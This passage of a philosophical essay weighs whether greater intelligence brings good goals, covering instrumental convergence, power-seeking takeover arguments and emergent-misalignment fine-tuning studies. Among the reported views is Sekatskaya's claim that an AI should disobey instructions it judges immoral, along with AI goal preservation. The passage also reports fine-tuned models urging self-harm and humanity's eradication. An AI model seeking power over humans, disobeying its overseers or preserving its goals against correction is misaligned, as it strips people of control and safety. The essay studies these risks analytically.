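Dung is right that strong internalism can't guarantee good behaviour. Häggström's package of claims might still be true, since it includes the further claim that sufficient intelligence brings obedience to moral truth. Some philosophers, including Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau, have held that moral reasons motivate any rational agent that is aware of them. If so, the murderous superintelligence has failed to grasp something. But this failure would make us safer only if it also limited what the machine can do, and it isn't obvious that it would. The machine could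 predict and plan for people's resistance without grasping why it shouldn't kill them.

Many internalists accept only *conditional internalism*, on which a sincere moral judgement brings a reason or motive if the person meets some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. On this view, a severely depressed woman can sincerely believe she ought to phone her mother but feel no motivation to do it. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal. If the condition is practical rationality, whether a superintelligence meets it depends on whether being very good at achieving goals makes a system rational in that sense, which Kant would have been more willing to believe than Hume.

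According to *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), an AI could have moral intentions whether or not internalism is true. But if moral knowledge doesn't motivate it, something else has to, such as training.

### How many philosophers accept the package?

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which Dung cites, 65.35 percent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88 percent towards anti-realism. Of these specialists, 41.18 percent favoured internalism and 44.80 percent favoured externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right and have no motive to do it.

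The argument needs realism and internalism together. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 percent of these philosophers would hold both, because

$$0.6535 \times 0.4118 \approx 0.27.$$

Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share holding both views is probably lower. If the same people answered both questions, it could be as low as 6.5 percent, because the two shares add up to 106.5 percent. Even those who hold both views needn't believe that moral knowledge *compels* an intelligent agent to act. On these figures, the combination is a minority position among the specialists, but we can't dismiss it.

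### Would the moral truth be good for us?

Häggström doesn't think the whole package would necessarily save humanity, even if it is true. He discusses a possibility from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which tells us to produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. A superintelligence that followed it would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into *hedonium*, the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far less efficient, so it would kill us and use the material.

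Bostrom suggests a compromise in which almost the whole accessible universe becomes hedonium but humans and animals keep the Milky Way. That would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. But we can make this compromise only if we can choose the AI's values. If the full package is true and hedonism is the correct morality, the AI would have no reason to spare our galaxy.

So the package can reduce the risk without removing it. Suppose a highly capable AI has a 20 percent chance of a fatal goal if the package is false and a 10 percent chance if it is true, because morality might turn out to favour our extinction. Someone who gives the package a probability of 25 percent should then put the chance of a fatal goal at

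$$0.75 \times 0.20 + 0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.175.$$

With these invented numbers, the risk falls from 20 percent to 17.5 percent. It would fall much further for someone confident both that the package is true and that morality favours our survival.

### Values an AI might choose to keep

In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) is more hopeful that an AI could come to share our values. She calls it "natural alignment" when an AI keeps or develops such values without being forced to. She thinks that if moral realism is true, there is a decent chance that humans and AI systems would discover the same values, much as they can prove the same theorems. But she adds that recognising an obligation doesn't make it impossible to break. Unlike physical laws, moral laws can be broken, and people break them all the time. She also thinks an AI that found our instructions immoral would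 have a duty to disobey them.

Natural alignment might happen without moral realism if AI systems faced pressures like those that shaped human morality. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both had to move through water. In the same way, any social species is likely to develop a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out. Sekatskaya says this depends on cooperation remaining mutually beneficial. The rule would also have to cover humans, which it would do only if the AI systems counted us as part of their group.

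She then asks why a superintelligence that could edit itself wouldn't delete its concern for us once it no longer needed us. She answers with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill", which would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps start to enjoy killing them. Most of us would refuse the pill even for a large reward, because we care about babies now. An AI that wholeheartedly cared about humans would refuse to delete that concern for the same reason.

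This thought experiment applies the argument for goal preservation to a good goal, but the argument works equally well for a bad one. A paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that made it compassionate. The thought experiment therefore suggests how good values might last, but not how an AI would get them. Sekatskaya thinks AI systems could come to hold such values as their own only if people stopped coercing them and gave them legal rights.

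### What people expect of intelligent machines

Many people seem to expect intelligence to bring moral motivation. Myers and Everett (2026) tested this in nine preregistered studies, described in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* They report 3,895 participants in total, although the samples they list add up to 3,913. In the five main studies, British participants read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI.

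One of these studies, with 362 participants, measured moral competence and moral motivation separately. The competence questions were about whether Tom or OmegaAI knew moral norms, could predict good and bad outcomes, and could justify its actions. The motivation questions were about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. The researchers told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal Tom or OmegaAI was working towards, which is the instrumental account. Participants rated a version with very low intelligence, then read that a breakthrough had raised its intelligence to a superhuman level and rated it again. The table shows the average changes on a seven-point scale, calculated from the study's statistical model.

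| Rating | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 (not statistically significant) | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

Participants expected the extra intelligence to improve OmegaAI's moral understanding more than its motivation. But they still expected its motivation to improve substantially, and by more than Tom's, even though the definition they had read doesn't specify which goals an intelligent agent has.

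Nobody told them what OmegaAI's goal was, so they may have reasonably assumed that a company would build it to help people, in which case a more capable version would be more helpful. The fairness question also mentioned being unbiased and impartial, which some people could have read as a matter of competence. Myers and Everett say that the public's beliefs don't settle whether the orthogonality thesis is true.

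The small fall in OmegaAI's perceived danger is weak evidence, and the last study conflicts with it. In that study, the researchers asked 365 people directly how a leap in intelligence would change Tom or OmegaAI. On average, people expected either one to become more strongly motivated to act morally and more trustworthy, but also more dangerous.

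## Is the ability to achieve goals enough to make a system dangerous?

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the participants in Myers and Everett's last study were reasonable to expect a more intelligent AI to be more dangerous. But this ability depends on tools, money, allies and position as well as thinking, so the definition has an ambiguity unrelated to reflection or morality.

### Thinking and power

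Suppose two copies of the same program both have the goal of making paperclips. One runs on a laptop, and its only contact with the world is a student who reads its answers. It persuades her to bend wire for an hour, and she makes 200 paperclips. The other copy runs a metalworking company with 400 employees and $50 million in the bank, and it makes ten million paperclips a day. Both copies think equally well. If intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve its goals in its actual circumstances, the copy that runs the company is far more intelligent, though most people would say it is only more powerful.

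Legg and Hutter's formula avoids this result because it scores an agent across a fixed set of environments, and the student and the company are part of those environments. Both copies therefore get the same score, but the score doesn't measure how much either could do tomorrow. The computer scientist John McCarthy separated thinking from resources more directly when he defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", a definition Matuschak quotes in *Rich Sutton*.

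How we define superintelligence affects the claim that one would be hard to control. If it means a system with far more ability than humanity to achieve its goals in the world, the claim is close to true by definition, because a system that people could easily switch off wouldn't have that ability. It is then an open question whether better thinking would give a program that much power. If it means only a system that thinks far better than we do, a superintelligence may be easier to build, but someone still has to show that we couldn't control it. Someone who predicts superintelligence from progress in machine thinking, then relies on the first definition to conclude that nobody could control it, is using "intelligence" in two senses.

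In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the writer Magnus Vinding responds to the saying that intelligence is our only advantage over lions. He argues that a competent head on a body without arms or legs couldn't escape from a lion, because it would lack the tools to do so. In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, Vinding (2017) describes human progress as many small steps along many axes. For example, better materials let people harvest more energy, which leads to more knowledge and better materials. A critic took him to mean that innate differences in intelligence matter little. Vinding asked for a quotation showing this, and confirmed only his view that humans do impressive things because they have tools.

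People invented the tools by thinking, but this took many generations, and someone born before farming had little power over the world despite having a brain much like ours. An AI would start from a better position because it would inherit what people have written down. If we connected it to the internet and a bank account, it could also act in the world from the beginning. Even the copy on the laptop could try to persuade the student to connect it, though its success would depend on her as well as on how well it argued. Better thinking can therefore bring power, but how much depends on the starting position, which people partly control.

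### Useful to have or worth pursuing?

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to explain why a powerful AI with a strange goal would probably be dangerous, even if that goal were only to count sand. Resources help with almost any goal, so the AI would have a reason to take as many as it could, including those that people need.

Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that this thesis relies on an inference from the claim that resources would be useful for an agent to *have* to the claim that the agent will probably *pursue* them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his own ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

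Getting rich might have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for a person. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks would be small is already assuming something about what the superintelligence wants. That answer seems too strong, because one drawback of pursuing a fortune is the risk of failing, and better planning reduces that risk whatever the agent wants.

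Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds a claim about how far an agent would go. He distinguishes three claims:

- *Goal realization*: certain things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to be achieved.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

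The argument for existential risk depends on systems pursuing their goals in catastrophic ways, which doesn't follow from the fact that power is useful. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Very few people would want permanent control over humanity.

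Thorstad's example shows that the inference fails for agents like him, who have several goals that restrain one another. A paperclip maximiser has no other goals to restrain it. We therefore need to know how likely an AI is to be more like the maximiser than like Thorstad.

### What does it take to promote a goal?

Philosophers used arguments about convergence long before Bostrom, usually to reach comforting conclusions. On a common reading, Kant argued that people will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so they all have a reason to want a world where people help one another. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin contrasts such arguments with Bostrom's frightening one and asks what it means for an action to *promote* a goal.

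Sharadin assumes that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Bostrom's argument then needs the premise that acting to acquire extreme levels of resources would promote almost any goal a superintelligence might have.

The natural account is that an action promotes a goal by making success more probable, but this requires something to compare the action with. Doing nothing doesn't always work as the comparison. Suppose a job applicant is certain to get the job as long as she doesn't pester anyone about it. Doing nothing promotes her goal, but it can't make success more probable than it would be if she did nothing.

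We could instead compare doing something with not doing it. Suppose another applicant will get the job if she writes to either the head of the department or the dean, and she'll write to the dean if she doesn't write to the head. Writing to the head guarantees her the job but doesn't make it more probable, because she would otherwise have got it by writing to the dean.

Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Writing to the head promotes getting the job if the alternative is writing to the college president, who would reject her, but not if the alternative is writing to the dean.

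This changes what Bostrom has to show. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but this is worrying only if an AI has to choose between those two options. In Sharadin's comparison, almost whatever a man called Brett wants, cooking and eating people rather than poison would promote it. That isn't a reason to avoid Brett, who has other things to eat. The dangerous claim is that, for almost any goal $G$,

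$$P(G \mid \text{pursue extreme resources}) > P(G \mid \text{pursue moderate resources}).$$

Sharadin thinks this is plainly false. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, he is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million.

Sharadin also considers a rival account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit the goal more closely. Each grain Bostrom's sand-counter counts brings the world closer to one in which it has counted them all, but acquiring resources doesn't in itself do so. By the same reasoning, buying flour wouldn't promote the goal of baking a cake, so the account seems to leave out much of what we call choosing means to an end. He notes that its defenders usually add something about probability, which brings back the question of what to compare.

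Which theory of promotion we choose matters less here than how the agent's options compare. A rational agent picks the best option it has, so there is a danger that it will pursue extreme resources if it expects this to serve its goal better than every harmless alternative. Sharadin is right that Bostrom needs this claim, which is stronger than the claim that extreme resources would promote the agent's goal.

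But Sharadin's gum example is harmless mainly because he wants the gum *right now*, which leaves no time to get rich. An AI that cared only about getting gum, with no deadline, might want spare money in case the shop was closed. If $1 gave it a 99 percent chance of success and a fortune gave it 99.9 percent, it would prefer the fortune.

Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, for which more resources always seem to help. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most of a superintelligence's possible goals are like this. He adds that trying to acquire extreme resources is harder than trying to acquire moderate ones, and can fail in more devastating ways. He gives himself as an example, saying he would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them.

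The risk of failure would deter a paperclip maximiser much less than it deters Sharadin. Suppose the maximiser can use moderate resources to make a million paperclips with certainty, or bid for the world's resources with a 1 percent chance of making a trillion and a 99 percent chance of making none. The bid has an expected value of ten billion paperclips, so the maximiser would choose the bid. Sharadin's stronger reply is that we need evidence about which goals an AI is likely to have.

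### An agent whose desires are unknown

In his draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow asks what we could predict if we knew nothing about the desires of a superintelligent agent he calls Sia. He grants for the sake of argument that Sia has desires and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He represents those desires by giving each way the world could turn out a number for how well it would satisfy her.

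The draw has to meet three conditions: Sia's expected satisfaction is the same for every world, her satisfaction with each world is as likely to fall a given distance above that expected value as below it, and her satisfaction with one world is independent of her satisfaction with any other.

In a single decision, Sia is then as likely to prefer one act to another as the other way round. If, for example, she wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for her to stop and hoard resources. With three or more options, she may be more likely to choose some than others. If the numbers follow a bell curve, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Gallow gives an example with three acts, which she has about a 38, 33 and 29 percent chance of choosing.

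Two more biases appear when Sia makes a series of decisions. In many simple cases, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. She also tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. If her desires for the prizes are independent draws from the same distribution, the first prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so there is a 90 percent chance that she'll wait.

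Gallow warns that seeking more choices isn't the same as seeking survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. If her desires are random and she sticks to a plan, she'll probably play, because more of the possible plans begin with playing. Gallow finds no general bias towards gaining resources or improving her own abilities. He concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence.

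A reader of Gallow's draft objected that in a long series of decisions, most random desires would favour gaining technology and resources early, because these give an agent more control over what comes later. Gallow replied that such first steps are favoured if they open up more plans but disfavoured if they leave more to chance, and that he had no idea which effect would be stronger. He stood by his result that, of any two complete plans, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. The reader answered that instrumental convergence is about plans that share a first step, not about pairs of complete plans. Suppose Sia has ten possible plans, nine of which begin by improving her technology. Even if she is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair, there could be a 90 percent chance that her favourite begins with technology. The reader also suggested a fully predictable case in which technology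 makes each later action ten times as strong without adding any options. Neither of the effects Gallow described applies there, yet improving technology first still looks like a good idea.

Gallow's third condition is also unrealistic. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will presumably like a world with a million and one. Real goals have this kind of structure, so results for random goals may understate how useful resources would be to the agents people worry about.

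Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* drops that condition. It assumes that an agent maximises expected utility over a finite set of outcomes and isn't indifferent to all of them. It also assumes that we don't know the agent's utilities, but that no outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite and no range of possible utilities has zero probability. Tarsney defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about.

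An agent is more likely than not to choose a position that lets it bring about everything another position does and more. It is virtually certain to choose one that extends what it can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. It will also accept some risk to reach a more powerful position. Suppose its present position is worth 0.6 to it, the more powerful position is worth 0.9, and trying and failing to reach that position is worth 0. It will take the gamble if the chance of failure is below one third, because at one third the gamble's expected value is $0.9 \times 2/3 = 0.6$, the same as its present position.

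These results apply only when one position is better in all respects, and most real choices involve trade-offs. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what such agents would tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out an outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. The table shows the expected utility of each position if good outcomes are worth 1 and bad ones 0.

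| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three good outcomes, one bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one good outcome, three bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent prefers the position that rules out the bad outcome, and the other agent prefers the one that favours the good outcome. We can't say which position an agent will choose without knowing which kind it is.

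*Absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. Every agent that maximises expected utility values it at least as highly as any other position, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney's results therefore predict more about an AI with a good chance of overpowering everyone than about one among many rivals. The AI on the laptop and the AI that runs the company might have the same goal, but only the second might find it worthwhile to try to take over.

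Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. He points out that power in his sense needn't come at anyone's expense. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza without anyone being disempowered.

### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

Thorstad examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which others have since extended. In a simplified case of the theorem, an agent can either shut down or enter a room where it can choose between two final states. We assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two states in the room, in any order. There are six ways to do this, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them. The agent does better by entering the room in the other four.

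Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version, in which an agent moves between states indefinitely and collects discounted rewards. Roughly, for most ways of reassigning the rewards, the best policy keeps more options open. They conjecture that such policies also tend to gather resources in ways that harm other agents.

Thorstad objects that keeping options open falls far short of disempowering humanity, since an agent whose goal was to save the whales would have the same reason to keep its options open. He also doubts that the danger would last, because engineers could easily avoid it by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that an agent can never leave. By the same method of counting, most assignments of rewards would then favour entering Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see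 that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and treat Dreamland like shutdown, then the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

Thorstad's most important objection is that reassigning rewards shows what agents with other goals would do, but not how likely anyone is to create such agents. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we added blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of reassigning his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

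Slightly wrong goals are not enough to make an AI dangerous either. As Thorstad points out, an AI that values people drinking green tea a little too highly is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those we would want it to have, but it is hardly a threat. To be catastrophic, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else enough to outweigh that concern.

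Thorstad is right that counting possible goals can't replace evidence about how AI systems acquire goals. But rejecting the counting argument is no reason to expect AI systems to have good goals. Thorstad's human upbringing helps to explain why he doesn't rob old ladies. He thinks that a superintelligence with an imperfect capacity for moral learning, trained on imperfect data, could reliably conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity. Dung would reply that it could reach this conclusion without being motivated to act on it.

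### Carlsmith's restatement

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the case for danger without relying on a definition of "intelligence". It describes the systems in question by three properties. A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy or persuasion. It has *agentic planning* if it makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world. It has *strategic awareness* if that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what the system could achieve by gaining power over people and its surroundings.

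In Thorstad's presentation, Carlsmith makes six claims about what will happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still seem attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity.
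6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's version of the argument avoids Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation, because it is about the same kind of system throughout and never claims that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They could still argue that a system with strategic awareness has a wide enough frame to question its goals, but that would be a reason to doubt that people will build misaligned systems of this kind, not a reason to call the argument invalid. Carlsmith treats each claim as conditional on the ones before it, so his estimate of how hard alignment is should already allow for any reflection that comes with these abilities.

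He also deals better with the gap between thinking and power. He defines advanced capability by skill at tasks that usually bring power, but a system that is brilliant at strategy might never gain any if it runs on a disconnected laptop. He treats the claim that such systems could disempower humanity as separate from the definition, so it needs its own evidence.

"Power" is the word most likely to change its meaning in this version. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Carlsmith writes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". That is true if power means the ability to bring about outcomes, which each of the friends ordering pizza has. But Carlsmith's fourth claim is about power *over humans*, which isn't useful by definition. An AI designing a bridge might need more computing time without needing power over anyone.

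Tarsney suggests how to connect the two senses. When agents want different things and won't defer to one another, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it. A misaligned AI's goals would differ from ours, so it might have a reason to weaken us. The strength of that reason would depend on how much the AI cared about the difference and what else it valued. An AI that wanted people to drink slightly more green tea would have little reason to overthrow a government, even if it could.

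## What do present AI systems show about the link between ability and goals?

Researchers can train real AI systems, retrain them and watch what they do, which can provide evidence about their likely goals that counting possible goals can't. In this research, "goal" has at least three meanings. It can refer to what the reward function favours, what the system is disposed to do, or what the system says it is trying to do. Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for answers that people like, and the chatbot learns to flatter its users but says, when asked, that it is trying to be honest. We may learn little about the other two kinds of goal from evidence about one.

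### Can training produce skill at any goal?

Dung argues that AI research already gives some reason to think goals and ability are independent. Developers train most leading systems at least partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system adjusts itself to score higher on a reward function that comes from outside the system. Chatbots first learn to predict human writing and then go through reinforcement learning, with rewards based on people's judgements of their answers. Dung claims that for almost any reward function, developers could train a system to excel at collecting the reward.

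Some game-playing programs of the 2010s fit this description. They became very good at scoring points in ways nobody wanted, for instance by moving in circles forever instead of playing as their designers intended. But each had learned only one game. Müller and Cannon could accept these examples, since they agree that a system confined to a game can be very good at achieving a pointless goal.

Dung adds that the reward must not be too rare, a qualification that matters more than he suggests. Suppose a program gets a reward only for finishing Minecraft, a building game that takes many thousands of steps to complete. At first the program will press buttons at random and practically never finish, so it will have no rewards to learn from. Designers can also reward it for exploring and collecting materials. This gives it a better chance of finishing, but its reward function no longer matches that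 goal exactly. With this method of training, some reward functions produce much more ability than others. An agent whose only goal was to finish might still be possible, but someone would have to build it another way.

Dung leaves open the broader question of whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks from almost any reward function. If it couldn't, broad ability would limit which rewards developers could use, and so indirectly which goals the system could have. Railton's hypothesis that good goals tend to develop along with intelligence describes one way this could happen. The game programs can't settle this question because none of them had broad ability.

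Developers also can't be sure which goal a system will end up with, even if they can choose any reward function. This weakens Dung's argument, because he takes the reward function to determine the goal, using "goal" loosely for a pattern in what a system does. Thorstad describes a program that researchers trained to open chests with keys, using a reward function that favoured opening chests. The program came to pursue keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*.

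Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer and smaller as systems grow more capable and learn from a wider range of situations, and he notes that many of the known examples involve very simple programs. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It replied that it wouldn't, because the point was to save lives and prevent suffering. This shows that the model understood what people would want, but it was only stating an aim, and the amoralist professor of ethics would have given the same answer. Experiments in which researchers retrained GPT-4o are better evidence of its dispositions.

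### Does learning from human text bring values along with ability?

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asks for computer code and receives code with a security flaw that the answer doesn't mention. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

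How often the models gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6 percent were on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports a rate of about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1.

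According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on secure code and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes, and neither had this effect. The teaching code had the same flaws, so the difference seems to lie in what the examples imply about whoever wrote the answer. Someone who secretly plants flaws in a stranger's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways too.

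This partly supports Heylighen's view that language models take their values from human writing, because the model seems to have drawn on what that writing conveys about untrustworthy people. But human writing is full of villains, so learning from it doesn't guarantee decent values. Heylighen thought that a language model designing a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh. Betley's experiment makes it hard to be that confident about a model fine-tuned on the wrong examples.

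The experiment also shows that it can be difficult to change one of a model's habits without changing others. Training the model on insecure code changed its other behavior as well as the code it wrote.

Nadaf looked inside a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, for an explanation. The same text produces different internal activity depending on whether the model has read that the speaker is reckless or careful. Nadaf extracted this difference before any harmful fine-tuning and found that much of it was shared across four unrelated subjects. Blocking the shared pattern throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. When Nadaf added the shared pattern to the original model without fine-tuning it, up to 45.4 percent of its answers were misaligned.

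But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the examples, so this method didn't separate the two. Nadaf's results for insecure code were also weaker than Betley's. The versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time. Those trained on the teaching examples did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, so the harmless framing didn't prevent broad misalignment in this model.

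Further evidence suggests that the original model affects how a narrow lesson spreads. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the effect is ordinary generalisation from data, and objects to explanations that treat the model as though it had adopted a malicious personality. Which description is better matters less for the link between ability and goals than the fact that the lesson spreads.

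The form of the training data also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning models on human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning them on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Perhaps a model can absorb a document as information about the world, whereas training on bad answers changes how the model itself answers.

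Training a model on a narrow task sometimes has little effect on its other behavior. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on Betley's insecure code in two ways. One adjusted all of the model's internal numbers. The other, LoRA, takes less computation and leaves those numbers unchanged while training a small set of additional ones. The LoRA version gave misaligned answers to 3.4 percent of unrelated questions, and the fully retrained version to 0.3 percent. But full retraining on bad medical advice produced broad misalignment at a rate of about 22 percent. The spread of misalignment therefore depended on both the training method and the training data.

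Developers can also set some of a model's preferences to precise levels. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning an open model towards several preset levels of risk tolerance, after which its choices closely matched the targets. Hitting a target for one preference is harder if everything else about the model must stay the same.

Domingues and colleagues tested how general emergent misalignment is by fine-tuning eight open models on each of thirteen datasets. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on 3,202 test items, and left out items on the same subject as the training. If $r$ is how often a model showed a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ is how often it did so afterwards, the score is

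$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

A model whose rate of the behaviour rose from 10 percent to 55 percent would score 0.45/0.90 = 0.5, because that is half of the possible increase. The table gives each model's average score. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of adjustable numbers.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
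| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

Fine-tuning on good answers to the same questions had almost no effect, so the bad answers were responsible. The effect had no clear relationship with model size. The two newest models changed least, which might mean that newer models' values are more stable. But Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and Domingues and colleagues suggest that their LoRA training may have had little influence on it. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost competence, since it also did almost seven percentage points worse on tests of ability. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

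Betley's insecure code was one of the weaker datasets. It produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models on the eight questions that had made the effect famous, although it increased discrimination. The dramatic results for GPT-4o are therefore a poor guide to what usually happens.

All these experiments concern dispositions, mostly those that are typical when someone fine-tunes a language model. They aren't evidence against the possibility of a capable system with bad goals. If anything, they support it, because average ability changed by less than two percentage points in six of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested.

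It is less clear that the fine-tuned models have *goals* in the sense that the argument for existential risk requires. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models each of 175 clear questions twenty times and sorted the answers into incompatible positions. A model whose answers split evenly between two positions counts as holding two. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic held an average of 1.06 positions per question. Narrowly fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 held about 1.1 to 2.3 times as many.

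When asked who it was, the version trained on insecure code gave answers that fell into five incompatible identities. Another version had learned innocent-looking facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. It often answered as Hitler when asked who it was, but it was just as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" These models produce alarming sentences, but they don't behave like a single malicious agent with a plan. Two of the least consistent versions had also become considerably worse at arithmetic, so some of their contradictions may come from general damage to the models.

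### Do more capable models have more coherent goals?

The paperclip maximiser is frightening because everything it does serves the same goal. An AI whose aims changed from one conversation to the next could still do great damage, but it would be less likely to carry out a long plan against humanity. So it matters whether AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable, and researchers have reached opposite conclusions.

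Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. Because a model's answers can vary, they described its utility for each outcome as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability that it prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

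$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts the distance between the two curves into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 percent of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more it behaves like an agent with a utility function.

The fit improved as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one less than 1 percent of the time. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest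 models chose the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

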